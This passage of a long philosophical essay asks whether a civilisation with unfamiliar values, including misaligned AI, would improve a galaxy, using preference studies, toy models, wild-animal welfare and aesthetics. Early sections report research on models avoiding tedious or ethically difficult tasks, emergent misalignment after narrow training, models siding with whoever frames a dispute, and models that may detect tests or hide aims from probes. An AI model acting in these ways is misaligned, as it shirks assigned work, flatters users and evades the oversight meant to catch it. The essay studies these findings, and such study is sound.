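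When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the correlation was about 0.2. When it could decline to choose between values in the abstract, the correlation rose to about 0.7, apparently because its weaker preferences were left out. But when models could decline in the dilemmas too, many did so most of the time, and the correlations fell to around zero or below. The models seem to have some fairly firm preferences but to be indifferent in many other cases, and this indifference doesn't show when they are forced to choose.

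A model that answers a written dilemma still doesn't have to act on its answer. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) therefore made 20 models do the tasks they chose. When offered a longer and a shorter version of the same task, the models chose the shorter one more often if the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative. More capable models showed this tendency more strongly. The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome and tasks that required ethical judgements.

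Nearly all the models' favourite questions were ones the researchers wrote to see what each model would produce when free to write anything. Wang and colleagues call this "leisure" and point out that developers don't seem to train for it. The preference might be an early sign of aims nobody intended, or it might mean only that a system trained to predict text tends to pick the prompt it can answer most readily. Either way, an aversion to dull work is very different from wanting to fill the galaxy with something.

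Training can also change behaviour far more widely than developers intend. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage is broad but uneven. None of the several training schedules it tested for one narrow task clearly avoided the damage while teaching the task equally well. A model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards.

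One possible explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from human writing, and later training selects one of them, the helpful assistant. A little more training might then select a different character. If so, a model that goes wrong may resemble a bad person more than a paperclip maximiser. Human writing includes many tyrants, so humanlike values aren't necessarily good. Whatever the explanation, a model's good behaviour today is weak evidence about its behaviour after more training.

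### Whether models settle down when they reflect

Most writers want to judge the future by values held after reflection, so it matters how a model's opinions would change if it thought for longer. At present, more thinking doesn't make them very stable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models designed to reason at length before answering. They changed their moral verdicts in 17 to 23 per cent of cases when the researchers asked for a verdict in a different way. The least stable, QwQ-32B, often checked its own reasoning and went back and forth between the alternatives without settling on consistent principles.

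Training a model to be firmer doesn't make it more independent. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model trained on its own moral arguments reversed its verdict in 6.6 per cent of difficult cases when the order of the options changed, down from 14.3 per cent before the training. But it accepted the user's framing slightly more often, in 7.5 per cent of cases, up from 5.2. In about 44 per cent of cases it still sided with whoever told the story, switching sides when the other person in the quarrel told it.

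Discussion between models also changes their opinions. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes debates between models on 1,000 posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. GPT-4.1 initially judged that the writer had not behaved badly in about 80 per cent of cases, compared with just over half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models also differed in how they revised their verdicts during the debates, so their final opinions depended partly on which models were debating.

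When copies of the same model talk freely to each other, the conversation can drift into effusive gratitude and abstract spiritual language, which the AI company Anthropic has called a "spiritual bliss" attractor. Lopez-Sola and colleagues let models talk to themselves for 60 messages, and several reached this state. After those conversations, the models gave the safest answers to later requests. This is mildly encouraging, but two copies that keep agreeing with each other aren't doing much philosophy. None of these experiments comes close to the long reflection Bostrom had in mind.

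### What an agent would do with a free hand

Researchers have also observed models without assigning them a task. Wang and colleagues told models that they had some free time and gave them web access and a sealed-off computer for up to ten turns. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports that 18 longer runs without a task produced patterns characteristic of each model rather than random exploration. The agents worked within the limits of the system they were given.

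But giving a model free time doesn't give it power. To tell humanlike values from a mask, we would need to see what the model did when it could get whatever it wanted and nobody could correct it. If researchers only pretend to give it that power, it may realise that it is being tested, as Christiano's simulated civilisations might. If they do give it that power, the result comes too late to be useful.

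Looking inside a model could help reveal its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple detectors to read preferences from a model's internal activity. In larger models, the detectors predicted choices almost as well as utilities worked out from the model's answers did. This is some evidence that the preferences aren't just produced at the last moment. But the detectors were trained on the model's own answers, so they would probably miss an aim that those answers concealed.

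Even if a model sincerely agreed with us on all 500 outcomes, Carlsmith's worry about extreme cases would remain. The model might rank kayaks, poverty and pandemics as we do, and still have quite different preferences about how to arrange a galaxy. Surveys of humans have the same limitation, because nobody in the 60 societies had control over anything that large.

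## Whether a world optimised for other ends beats one left alone

We can ask whether an unfamiliar civilisation would improve a galaxy by rearranging it, even though we may never learn what arrangement it would choose. Left alone, the galaxy might contain untouched nature, or only lifeless rock and stars. An agent with strange aims could do some good while pursuing them, or it could use up everything we care about.

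### Parallel, orthogonal and opposed preferences

Brauner and Grosse-Holz represent preferences as arrows. One arrow represents our reflected preferences and points towards the worlds we would most like, and a second represents another agent's preferences. The arrows are parallel if the agent wants exactly what we want, and opposed if it sees value exactly where we see disvalue. They are orthogonal, or at right angles, if the agent cares about things that don't matter to us and is indifferent to the things that do.

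They expect many future agents to have values somewhere between parallel and orthogonal to ours, and very few to have opposed values. Agents who reflect carefully, with more time and better information than we have, should tend to want what we would want if we reflected too. Agents who don't reflect could end up wanting almost anything, but there are far more ways to differ from us than to be our exact opposite. A paperclip maximiser, for example, has nothing against happy people. So if powerful agents get what they want, some will deliberately create things we value and hardly any will deliberately create things we hate, which should make the average result good.

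An invented example shows how rare enemies might be. Suppose that worlds differ in 100 independent ways, and that an agent's preferences point in a random direction among them. We can score how well they match ours by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are parallel, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. In n dimensions, the cosine between random directions has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.1 when n is 100. About 95 per cent of random agents would score between −0.2 and 0.2, and fewer than one in ten million would score below −0.5. If worlds differed in only two ways, a third of random agents would score below −0.5, so the argument works only if there are many things an agent could care about.

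The average cosine is still zero, because a random agent is as likely to lean slightly against us as slightly towards us. Any optimism has to come from agents whose preferences aren't random. If one agent in ten shared our values and the other nine had random preferences, the average cosine would be 0.1, which is a reason to be hopeful about an agent we know nothing about. We would lose that reason for hope about the lattice builders if we learned that they were among the other nine.

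An agent whose values are nearly orthogonal to ours can still do harm. If it moves the world 1,000 steps in a direction that has a cosine of −0.1 with ours, it takes the world 100 steps away from what we want. Brauner and Grosse-Holz seem to accept this, since in one made-up example they give a world run by indifferent agents a value of −5 and a world run by agents with our reflected values a value of 100. With even odds, the average is 47.5, but the indifferent agents' world is slightly worse than an empty one. Someone who cares much more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness might give the same two worlds −100 and −10, and would then prefer an empty world to both.

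### Harm that nobody intends

People have often done terrible harm without wanting to. Besides factory farming, Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention slave owners, who wanted cheap labour. Orthogonal preferences can also lead to opposite actions. Conservationists want to preserve a forest, while people who worry about wild animals want less suffering in it. Neither group's goal is something the other hates, yet one may want to protect the forest and the other to clear it. They still have more room for compromise than real enemies would.

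Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect powerful agents to have good lives, because such agents will probably look after themselves and cooperate with one another. They are less sure about beings with no power, who could be far more numerous. These might include animals that settlers take to new planets, robots that can feel, and minds simulated for experiments or entertainment. If the powerful agents don't care about these beings, their welfare will be whatever it is by default.

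For creatures that evolved, the default may be bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give some reasons, which they credit to the researcher Carl Shulman, why natural selection could make pain stronger than pleasure. Animals escape painful things as fast as they can and linger over pleasant ones, so pain has less time to change their behaviour. A single deadly injury can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal adds nearly as many. And pleasure has to fade, because an animal that never tired of eating would neglect everything else. Designers of artificial minds would be free to ignore these pressures, but nobody knows what the default would be for such minds.

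Brauner and Grosse-Holz remain fairly optimistic because they think even a little concern would prevent much suffering, since most of it could probably be avoided with little loss of productivity. Like Greenblatt, they also expect what agents create on purpose to outweigh what they create by accident.

A critic of their article doubted this, partly because good and bad may not be equally easy to produce. If a good world needs several things at once, as in Forethought's product of factors, an agent that isn't trying to make one will almost never make one by chance. Pain, however, is bad on its own. The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks a world of intense but mindless pleasure isn't very good, while a world of intense physical pain is vastly worse than nothing. If he is right, accidents will do more harm than good on average, even if they produce pleasure as often as pain. This is a serious problem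 for anyone who values many different things, but a classical utilitarian can reply that mindless pleasure is very good.

The critic also expected that the agents who spread through space would mostly be those who favour spreading, and that they would increase suffering as a by-product of increasing life. Brauner and Grosse-Holz had roughly estimated whether humans in space would relieve more suffering than they caused, assuming that our descendants would devote 40 times as many resources to helping others as to harming them. The critic thought that 10 times was the most anyone could justify, and this change alone reversed the answer. Neither figure rests on much evidence, so I wouldn't put much weight on either version of the estimate.

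### What happens to whatever an agent leaves out

An agent pursuing its own aims may need the same matter and energy that we need for ours, although the arrows make the two sets of aims look independent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this problem mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In the model, a person values several attributes of the world and wants more of each, while a machine works to increase only some of them. Raising any attribute uses up limited resources, and each attribute has a minimum below which it can't fall.

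If the machine settles into a final state, every attribute that doesn't count towards its score will be at its minimum. If one of these attributes were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little and use the resources this released to raise an attribute that does count. That would increase its score, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and they add the four scores together. The squares of the scores can't total more than 100. Suppose that revenue and quality start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. A system that maximises only revenue and quality will at first improve things, and when all four scores reach 5 the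 total is 20. But it keeps going until revenue and quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are 0. The total is then 14.1, which is worse than where it started. (The starting scores are invented, but the limit is the one in the paper.)

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that losing the ignored attributes isn't always a disaster. They prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if any sufficiently large change to the world, in whatever direction, is either impossible or bad, and if at least one ignored attribute can fall far enough. They also find that the machine does no harm if it somehow keeps everything it ignores exactly as it was, because any gain in its score is then also a gain for the person.

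How much we can infer from this about the lattice builders depends on what was there before them. In a dead star system, friendship, knowledge and happiness are already at zero, so builders who ignore them can't reduce them. On a living planet, they could destroy a great deal. The minimum may also be below zero. If the builders need workers, and workers who suffer take fewer resources than workers who don't, the ignored attribute is the workers' welfare, which could become very negative. If the workers that take the fewest resources are machines that feel nothing, it will stay at zero.

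In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare pursuing an arbitrary goal with doing very little. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot with a random goal will try to rearrange the world into whatever best satisfies that goal. Marklund and colleagues score worlds from −1 to 1 and suppose that nearly all possible arrangements score close to 0, while the current world scores much better. It follows that an agent with a random goal is catastrophic if it is skilled enough to achieve that goal, but safe if it is incompetent.

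They then prove how much information about our preferences a goal must contain to be safe:

information ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest chance a capable agent could have of bringing about any single outcome. D grows as the safe level rises further above what an arbitrary goal would achieve. If the safe level is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal achieves about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the goal must contain at least 2.3 billion bits of information about what we want, or roughly 290 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic cases to need far more. The simplest version of their proof assumes that the value of one outcome can't be inferred from the value of any other, which makes our preferences seem much harder to convey than they probably are. Aliens' goals might also already contain some of this information, because natural selection shaped them too.

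This model assumes that the present world scores well above an arbitrary one, which is reasonable for an Earth full of people but not for empty space. Since most arrangements score close to 0, a typical world built for an arbitrary goal would be much worse than ours but about as good as empty space.

### How far a little concern goes

Perhaps few agents are completely indifferent to what we value. Suppose there are 100 units of resources to divide between w, which we value, and c, which only the other agent wants. We value w units at √w, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. An even split is worth √50, or about 7.1, to us, while an agent that cares only about c leaves us with 0.

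Now give the agent a slight interest in w, so that it maximises

√c + 0.1√w

The agent will shift resources between c and w until another unit would be worth the same to it in either. This happens when 1/(2√c) equals 0.1/(2√w), which makes w a hundredth of c. Out of 100 units, w gets 0.99, which is worth 1.0 to us. If the agent has ten thousand times as many resources, it divides them in the same proportions, but w's share is worth far more to us.

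| Who decides | Resources | Amount of w | Value to us |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even split | 100 | 50 | 7.1 |
| Agent that wants only c | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent with slight concern for w | 100 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| The same agent | 1,000,000 | 9,901 | 99.5 |

We would therefore lose by exchanging a world that already contained 50 units of w for a small civilisation of this kind. The agent needs about fifty times the original resources to leave us as well off as the even split did. With more than that, a civilisation that hardly cares about w would be better for us than a small one that gives w half of everything. We would do better still if we controlled the million units ourselves, since they would be worth 1,000 to us.

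Scale helps here only because the agent also values each extra unit of c less than the last. If it maximised c + 0.1w instead, a unit of c would always be worth ten times as much to it as a unit of w, and it would spend nothing on w however rich it became. So the answer depends on how much the agent has, whether its main desire weakens as it is satisfied, and whether it has any concern for what we value. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser meets neither of the last two conditions, though a civilisation of evolved creatures with many different wants might meet both.

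Side effects can outweigh the benefit. Suppose making c causes some suffering, so that each unit of c subtracts 0.001 from the value of the world. With 100 units of resources, the agent's slight concern for us adds 1.0 and the suffering subtracts 0.1, so the world is still better than nothing. With a million units, the concern adds 99.5 but the suffering subtracts about 990. The total becomes negative at around 10,000 units, because the good we get from w grows with the square root of the agent's resources while the harm grows in direct proportion to them. A huge civilisation that cares a little about us may therefore be very good or very bad, depending on whether each unit of c does even this small amount of harm.

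### Compared with wild nature

Judging the lattice against a planet full of wildlife would be easier if we knew whether the animals' lives were worth living. In 1995, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature because most animals die young. He supported the argument with a mathematical proof and named the conclusion the Buddhist Premise.

The proof contained a mistake, which he and the economist Zach Groff corrected more than two decades later in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (Groff and Ng, 2019). In the paper, enjoyment rewards success in reproducing and suffering punishes failure. Feelings use resources such as energy, and a species has a limited supply for them. If nearly every animal fails, suffering uses up those resources nearly every time, so selection should favour milder suffering. Groff explains that people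 who reason only from the number of early deaths miss this pressure.

In the paper's main illustration, n is the number of animals that fail for each one that succeeds, M is the budget per animal, and α sets how much feeling an animal gets for a given cost. Average suffering minus average enjoyment is

[(n − 1) × ln((αM + 1)(n + 1)/2) − n × ln n] / (n + 1)

Suppose nine animals fail for every one that succeeds. If αM is 1, the nine suffer about 0.9 between them and the successful one enjoys 2.3, so enjoyment exceeds suffering. If αM is 9, the nine suffer about 15.4 and the successful one enjoys only 3.9. The same failure rate can therefore produce net enjoyment or net suffering, and the balance shifts towards suffering in species with more intense feelings.

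This doesn't show that wild animals are happy. Groff says that suffering may well predominate, but that the model no longer proves it. He worries that many writers believe suffering predominates because they have read work that relies on the original paper. One reader of his post had never given the proof much weight because he found it speculative and biologically unrealistic. He would rather judge from how animals behave, despite the danger of imagining ourselves in their place. He also thought that most of the disagreement is about values. If pleasure in other animals can't make up for one animal's unbearable suffering, then suffering outweighs pleasure whatever the averages are.

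Even people who agree about what animals feel have to decide how much each animal counts. Choosing between neuron counts and their square roots as weights flipped the sign of the model by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, and it can do the same for a planet without humans. Such a planet might have one large animal whose life is worth +1 and 10,000 tiny ones, each with a millionth as many neurons and a life worth −1 before weighting. The tiny animals subtract 0.01 if weighted by neuron count, leaving the planet worth +0.99, but they subtract 10 if weighted by the square root, which makes it worth −9.

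Suppose builders who share none of our values painlessly replace the planet's wildlife with an unfeeling lattice. From a welfarist point of view, this makes the world better if the planet is worth −9 and worse if it is worth +0.99. But we can't assume that a civilisation will replace nature rather than spread it. The critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz considered a one-in-a-million chance that our descendants will fill a million Earth-sized planets with wildlife, or simulate that much of it. In expectation, this adds another Earth's worth of wild animals, so even a very small chance of spreading nature could outweigh anything people do to help the animals on this planet.

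### Compared with nothing

The empty world seems to be a simpler baseline, but even welfarists, who all give it a value of zero, disagree about which other worlds are better than it and which are worse.

Total utilitarians think that adding a life makes the world better if the life contains more good than bad. On critical-level theories, the life's welfare must also be above some higher level. For example, a total utilitarian would value a world of a trillion people, each with a welfare of 1, at a trillion. If the critical level is 2, each life counts as −1 and the world is worth minus a trillion. As Bentham's Bulldog notes, the best possible world according to total utilitarianism might therefore be bad according to a critical-level theory, though its builders would be following one of the most plausible moral views we have.

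Other people rank emptiness higher because they don't think happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. Total utilitarianism implies that a world of perfectly happy people is worse than a world where even more people are in constant agony, as long as the second world also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. The critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz found this very hard to accept, and preferred views on which no amount of mild pleasure makes up for torture. On those views, nearly any large civilisation, and perhaps even a single human city, is worse than empty space, because somebody in it will probably suffer terribly.

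Attitudes to risk can also favour an empty world. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues that we may give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and that doing so sometimes makes extinction look better than survival. Suppose that an alien civilisation has a 90 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −50. Its expected value is +4, which is better than an empty world's 0. One cautious rule keeps the same values for the outcomes but makes us less willing to gamble on them. We start from the worst outcome and add the possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. This gives −50 + 0.81 × 60, or −1.4, which is worse than an empty world.

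A lifeless world may also be worth something in itself. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* mentions that ecological damage could affect a world's value apart from anyone's welfare. Someone who thinks the canyons of Mars have value of their own could say the same about damage to a lifeless planet, and would then place the empty world somewhat above zero.

### How far short of the best

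Being better than an empty world is a low standard. Bentham's Bulldog compares three kinds of future that are far from empty. In an optimal world, agents arrange everything according to the right values. In a compromise world, they follow a bargain among reasonable moral views. An example is a parliament in which 50 per cent of the members are total utilitarians, 30 per cent care only about people who will exist anyway and 20 per cent hold a critical-level theory. In an unguided world, as in ours, nobody directs resources towards any particular moral view.

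Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise world has less than 10 per cent of the value of an optimal one, and that an unguided world has less than 10 per cent of the value of a compromise world, and so less than 1 per cent of the value of an optimal one. The main reason for the second gap is that people aren't interested in doing whatever is best, which would waste much more value once they had much better technology.

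These are guesses in a personal essay, and "less than 1" could include an unguided world that is worse than nothing. The ranking also has no obvious place for the lattice, whose builders direct their resources towards something that may have no value. Their world could be worth less than an unguided one, where at least some people use their share to make themselves and their friends happy.

### The value of the untouched

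All of these comparisons treat a world left alone as a stock of materials or a sum of welfare. Some people think this misses much of that world's value. In "Faking Nature" (1982), the philosopher Robert Elliot considered companies that promise to restore a wild landscape after mining it. He argued that even if they put back every dune and plant, something would be missing, as it is from a perfect forgery of a painting. We value the landscape partly because of how it came to be there, and nobody can manufacture that history. Elliot didn't claim that everything natural is good, since disease is natural too.

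If he is right, no optimiser, however skilled, can replace what it destroys by building a better copy. But what counts as destruction is less clear when the builders aren't human. Coral polyps change the sea floor to suit themselves, and we admire reefs as part of nature. The lattice builders may have evolved too. Anyone who thinks the lattice spoils its star systems but a reef doesn't spoil the sea probably has to appeal to the builders' ability to plan and to choose to leave things alone.

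Carlsmith discusses this attitude in "On green" (2024), named after a colour in the card game *Magic: The Gathering* that stands for nature and for accepting one's place in it. He begins with the complaint that green has encouraged people to put up with death and with the suffering of wild animals. One could defend green as caution, since we often destroy things before we understand them, or as respect for other creatures' boundaries. Carlsmith suspects that neither explanation is complete, and that we sometimes see something worth respecting in a forest that isn't useful to us and that nobody asked us to help.

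Caution is the easiest part of this attitude to defend to someone who doesn't share it. A civilisation can build on an untouched planet later, but can't restore one it has taken apart. This gives it a reason to wait, though not for ever, and a weaker one if animals on the planet are suffering in the meantime.

The rest depends on whether one untouched place can replace another. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, so a lattice made from ten thousand systems alters only about one in ten million. Someone who wants the galaxy to contain plenty of wilderness has lost almost nothing. On Elliot's view, though, each altered system had its own history, and the remaining systems don't make up for its loss.

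## What art, science and philosophy show about a civilisation

Someone who regrets what the lattice replaced might regret it less after learning that the builders compose music and keep observatories. People often judge strange civilisations by such pursuits, as Hoel does with Shakespeare. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander points out that some of these pursuits would be useful for any goal. Even a paperclip maximiser would study physics, because physics would help it make more paperclips. Others may depend on quirks of the human mind. Art may come mostly from a drive to advertise one's qualities to others, and he thinks music is a side effect of how our brains work. A mind ruthlessly optimised for one goal might have neither art nor music.

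If he is right, we can learn very little from a civilisation's physics about whether to be glad it exists, but we might learn a good deal from its songs.

### Science as a means

Suppose each research programme uses up 0.1 per cent of everything the lattice builders will ever make. An early programme doubles their output, a later one adds 1 per cent, and a third adds 0.01 per cent. Builders who want knowledge only as a means would cancel the third programme because it uses more than it adds, but curious builders might continue it.

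Inquiry could remain useful for a very long time, though, because a discovery made once can be used everywhere. For builders with 10²² stars, an improvement of one part in a billion gains as much as ten trillion extra stars would. They could use the output of a million stars to find it and still gain far more than they used. So they might do physics for millions of years without caring about it for its own sake. They would be much less likely to study something of no use to them, such as how extinct birds sang on a planet they had already taken apart.

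Even research with no apparent use would not be enough to show that the aliens were curious. We would also have to know why they paid for it, because a purely practical civilisation might fund such research in case it proved useful later. The mathematician G. H. Hardy boasted in 1940 that his work had no practical use, but number theory, one of his subjects, now helps to protect bank payments.

We can learn even less about a civilisation from its technology, since technology doesn't always need science. Smiths made good steel for centuries before anyone understood what carbon does to iron. In *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*, Whiteson and Warner question whether even technologically advanced aliens would do physics, or any kind of science. They might get a long way by trial and error, although learning to dismantle planets that way would be slow.

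### The same sums and different questions

If aliens have a science, we might expect to recognise it, because they live in the same universe. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that aliens would think enough like us to hold a conversation if they wanted to. He reasoned that every mind has limited space, time and materials, and so needs ways to represent things, causes and goals. He also thought evolving minds would keep finding the same few ideas, because some simple ideas have no simple alternatives.

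Minsky's main example is arithmetic. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that follows a list of rules for reading and changing symbols. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow began working through all possible machines, starting with the shortest lists of rules. Most of the first few thousand stopped, erased their input or repeated the same steps for ever. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly lengthened a string of symbols by one, which is a simple form of counting. Minsky concluded that a mind searching through simple processes would find ordinary counting long before any alternative.

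Arithmetic is also hard to change in small ways. If aliens treated 139 and 145 as the same number, they could subtract 139 from both and conclude that 6 equals 0, so their counting couldn't distinguish six sheep from none.

The experiment covered only very small machines in one notation, and Minsky called his arguments very weak. He also accepted that they might apply only to the early stages of a mind's development, when it is still concerned with survival and controlling the physical world. After that, we might not be able to sympathise with what it came to find important.

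The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in *Extraterrestrial Science*, doubts that thinking beings inevitably develop natural science. He thinks science depends closely on the inquirers' physical, biological and social make-up and on their culture. He expects the science of remote aliens to be as inaccessible to us as the science of our own remote future. The historian of astronomy Steven Dick used to assume that science had to be the same everywhere. In *5 Quirky Questions For Alien Hunters* (2018), he credits philosophers such as Rescher with convincing him that the orientation, concepts and content of alien science could all differ from ours.

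Our physics owes much to people who watched the planets. According to *Xenology*, a book about extraterrestrial life, a Newton who had started from geology might have found the laws of heat and diffusion before those of motion and gravity. Physics Today's *Science is indeed special* describes imaginary galaxy-sized beings made of dark matter, whose physics leaves out electrons and protons because the beings hardly interact with those particles.

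Minsky and Rescher could both be right, since aliens might use the same arithmetic to investigate different things. The lattice builders might agree with us about every sum and measurement but have no interest in how life began.

### Whether a settled agent would question its goals

Philosophy seems even easier for such builders to do without, since they would judge any change of goal by how many lattices it led to. If they expected to complete 1,000 lattices, and a century of moral philosophy had a 10 per cent chance of persuading them to build none, they would lose 100 lattices in expectation. The philosophy would be worth doing only if it made them more than 11 per cent more productive whenever they decided to carry on.

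The lattice builders would still need some philosophy. Peter de Blanc pointed out in 2011 that an agent may define its goal in terms of one theory of the world and then find that the theory is wrong. Builders who want their lattice to fill as much space as possible will face this problem if they learn that space isn't a basic feature of the universe. They can't learn from physics what they should want instead. They may also have to decide how to treat tiny chances of enormous gains, which matters for almost any goal. So they might have superb logicians even if nobody among them asks whether lattices are worth building.

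Agents with less settled goals have more reason to ask what they should value. Evolved creatures usually want several things that conflict. A woman torn between her work and her family can't look up her goal, so she has to think about what she cares about. If we found a civilisation that argued about ethics, we could guess that its members had conflicting desires, or at least disagreed with one another. We couldn't infer that they treated anybody well, since Aristotle defended slavery and also wrote some of the most admired moral philosophy we have.

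### Art with nobody to impress

According to the signalling account of art, people dance, joke and write poetry partly to display qualities that others can't easily see. The standard example from nature is the peacock's tail. Suppose a mate is worth 4 units to a peacock, and growing a splendid tail uses up 2 units for a healthy bird and 6 for a sickly one. Only the healthy bird gains by growing one, so peahens can treat the tail as a reliable sign of health.

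A mind with no rivals, mates or allies has nobody to convince, so it would lack this reason to make art. But if it had evolved among others, it might keep its taste for art after they were gone, as humans keep a taste for novelty that no longer helps them. Emily Dickinson wrote nearly 1,800 poems and published about ten, so the drive to make art can evidently survive without much of an audience.

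According to the by-product account, art is a side effect of abilities that evolved for other reasons. In 1997 the psychologist Steven Pinker compared music to cheesecake. Our ancestors evolved a liking for fat and sugar, and cooks later combined the two. Similarly, a solitary mind that enjoyed finding patterns might learn to make them for its own pleasure. It would make the kinds of patterns it enjoyed, and we might not recognise them as art.

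Rivals therefore give an agent a reason to make art as a signal, but they also put it at a disadvantage if it spends effort on art that is only a useless side effect. A mind without rivals has less reason to show off, but more freedom to spend time on useless art.

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) gives several reasons to doubt that signalling would preserve art among advanced beings. Many of nature's most flamboyant displays attract mates, but advanced beings might reproduce by copying themselves. They might also find ways to prove their qualities that use fewer resources, as lenders already rely on bank statements more than on expensive watches. If a vet could certify a peacock's health using fewer resources than the tail requires, the bird would do better without the tail. Some displays also have no value apart from their cost. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl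 people of the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth.

In a video about mate choice, Tim Tyler says display is more likely to persist. He observes that humanity has abundant resources and no predators, and he doubts that competition within the species will be strong enough to limit sexual selection. Both men could be right about different civilisations, depending on how much effort their members can spare for display.

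### What competition might remove

Single-minded agents could take over even if nobody set out to create them. Bostrom imagines a world of uploads, which are human minds copied onto computers. An upload can hire a specialised module to do its arithmetic, and later others to handle language and even decisions about its personal life. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient and gradually lose out to the others.

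Eventually there might be no complete human-like minds, only modules and vast combinations of modules. Bostrom compares these combinations to corporations, which most people value only for what they do for humans and other creatures that can feel. If the modules and their combinations felt nothing, the society could be immensely rich and clever, but nobody would benefit from its wealth.

In his other scenario, the workers remain conscious but have nothing to enjoy. People now spend much of their lives on friendship, games, art and philosophy for their own sake. These inclinations helped our ancestors have more descendants, but they may not do so in future. Competition might favour constant, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

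Those who kept their hobbies wouldn't necessarily die out. If they and everyone else began as two equally rich groups, and the hobbyists' wealth grew by 2 per cent a year while the others' grew by 3, the hobbyists would be 400 million times as rich after 1,000 years but would own only about one part in 17,000 of the total. Bostrom thinks this would still be a disaster, because their competitors would have used up space and matter that could have supported better lives. He also doubts that the hobbyists could keep such powerful neighbours from taking their property.

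His remedy is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, and it could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that still enjoyed themselves. A lesser power that did the same would fall behind its rivals. However, a singleton only makes such protection possible, since a paperclip maximiser in sole control of a galaxy would also have no rivals but wouldn't support poets.

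Bostrom argues that the long rise from simple life to human beings gives us no good reason to trust where evolution will lead next, though he doesn't claim that either scenario will happen. Competition might preserve curiosity and play, but only as far as they were useful. Finding a civilisation with a great deal of art and no obvious use for it would give us some evidence that its members weren't struggling to survive.

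### Beauty that nobody sees

Bostrom's rich and empty society might still contain beautiful things. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody has ever seen or ever could see. One has mountains, rivers, sunsets and everything else we find beautiful, and the other is a heap of filth. Moore thought it would be better for the beautiful world to exist. He was disagreeing with Henry Sidgwick, who had argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that it wouldn't be rational to make nature beautiful if no one could ever contemplate it.

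Moore's thought experiment is hard to carry out fairly. We have to picture the two worlds to compare them, which makes us spectators of both, and the disgust we feel at the filth is our own. Sidgwick could say that our preference would disappear if we managed to leave ourselves out.

Later in the same book, Moore said that the value of unseen beauty was negligible compared with the value of somebody's enjoying it. He believed that a whole could be worth much more than the sum of its parts. For instance, a beautiful valley and a mind with nothing to admire might each be worth 1, while a mind admiring the valley might be worth 100. In *Ethics* (1912), he was inclined to think that nothing could be good in itself unless it included some feeling. Even Moore would therefore have found little of value in the art galleries of a civilisation that felt nothing.

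Art might also matter as evidence that a civilisation's members are conscious. Someone who valued art only for this reason wouldn't mind an alien species having no music if they already knew that the aliens were conscious and happy, because they would no longer need the evidence. A total utilitarian would mind only if music could make the aliens happier. Moore would still think that the aliens lacked one of the greatest goods, as would anyone who thinks that happiness is better when it comes from something worth enjoying.

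### Whether we could recognise the signs

Using art as evidence of a mind requires some ability to tell what sort of mind made it. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery tested this with poetry in 2024. They gave each of 1,634 people ten poems, five by a well-known poet such as Emily Dickinson or Sylvia Plath and five by ChatGPT-3.5 imitating that poet. The readers correctly said whether a human or a machine had written a poem 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance.

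In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems for qualities such as beauty and rhythm. They gave lower ratings when told that a machine had written a poem, whether or not this was true, but overall they rated the machine's poems higher than the human poems. Porter and Machery suggest that the machine's poems were easier to understand, and that some readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence.

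Most of the readers were not experts, and ChatGPT-3.5 is now very old. In 2025, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon ran a harder test, using prose in the styles of award-winning authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the work of trained human writers to that of models given only instructions and examples. But when the researchers trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the machine's version.

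These results show which works readers prefer, not which are better. They are stronger evidence against the idea that we can infer the maker from the work. Poems by models trained on human writing would resemble ours whether or not the models felt anything. Aliens who had never encountered us couldn't have copied our poems, so if they produced something we recognised as poetry, it would be better evidence that their minds resembled ours. However, we would also be more likely to overlook their poetry. Even on Earth, people disagree about whether a male bowerbird is making art when he arranges coloured objects around a structure of twigs to attract a mate.

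### Proofs that are true and proofs that are interesting

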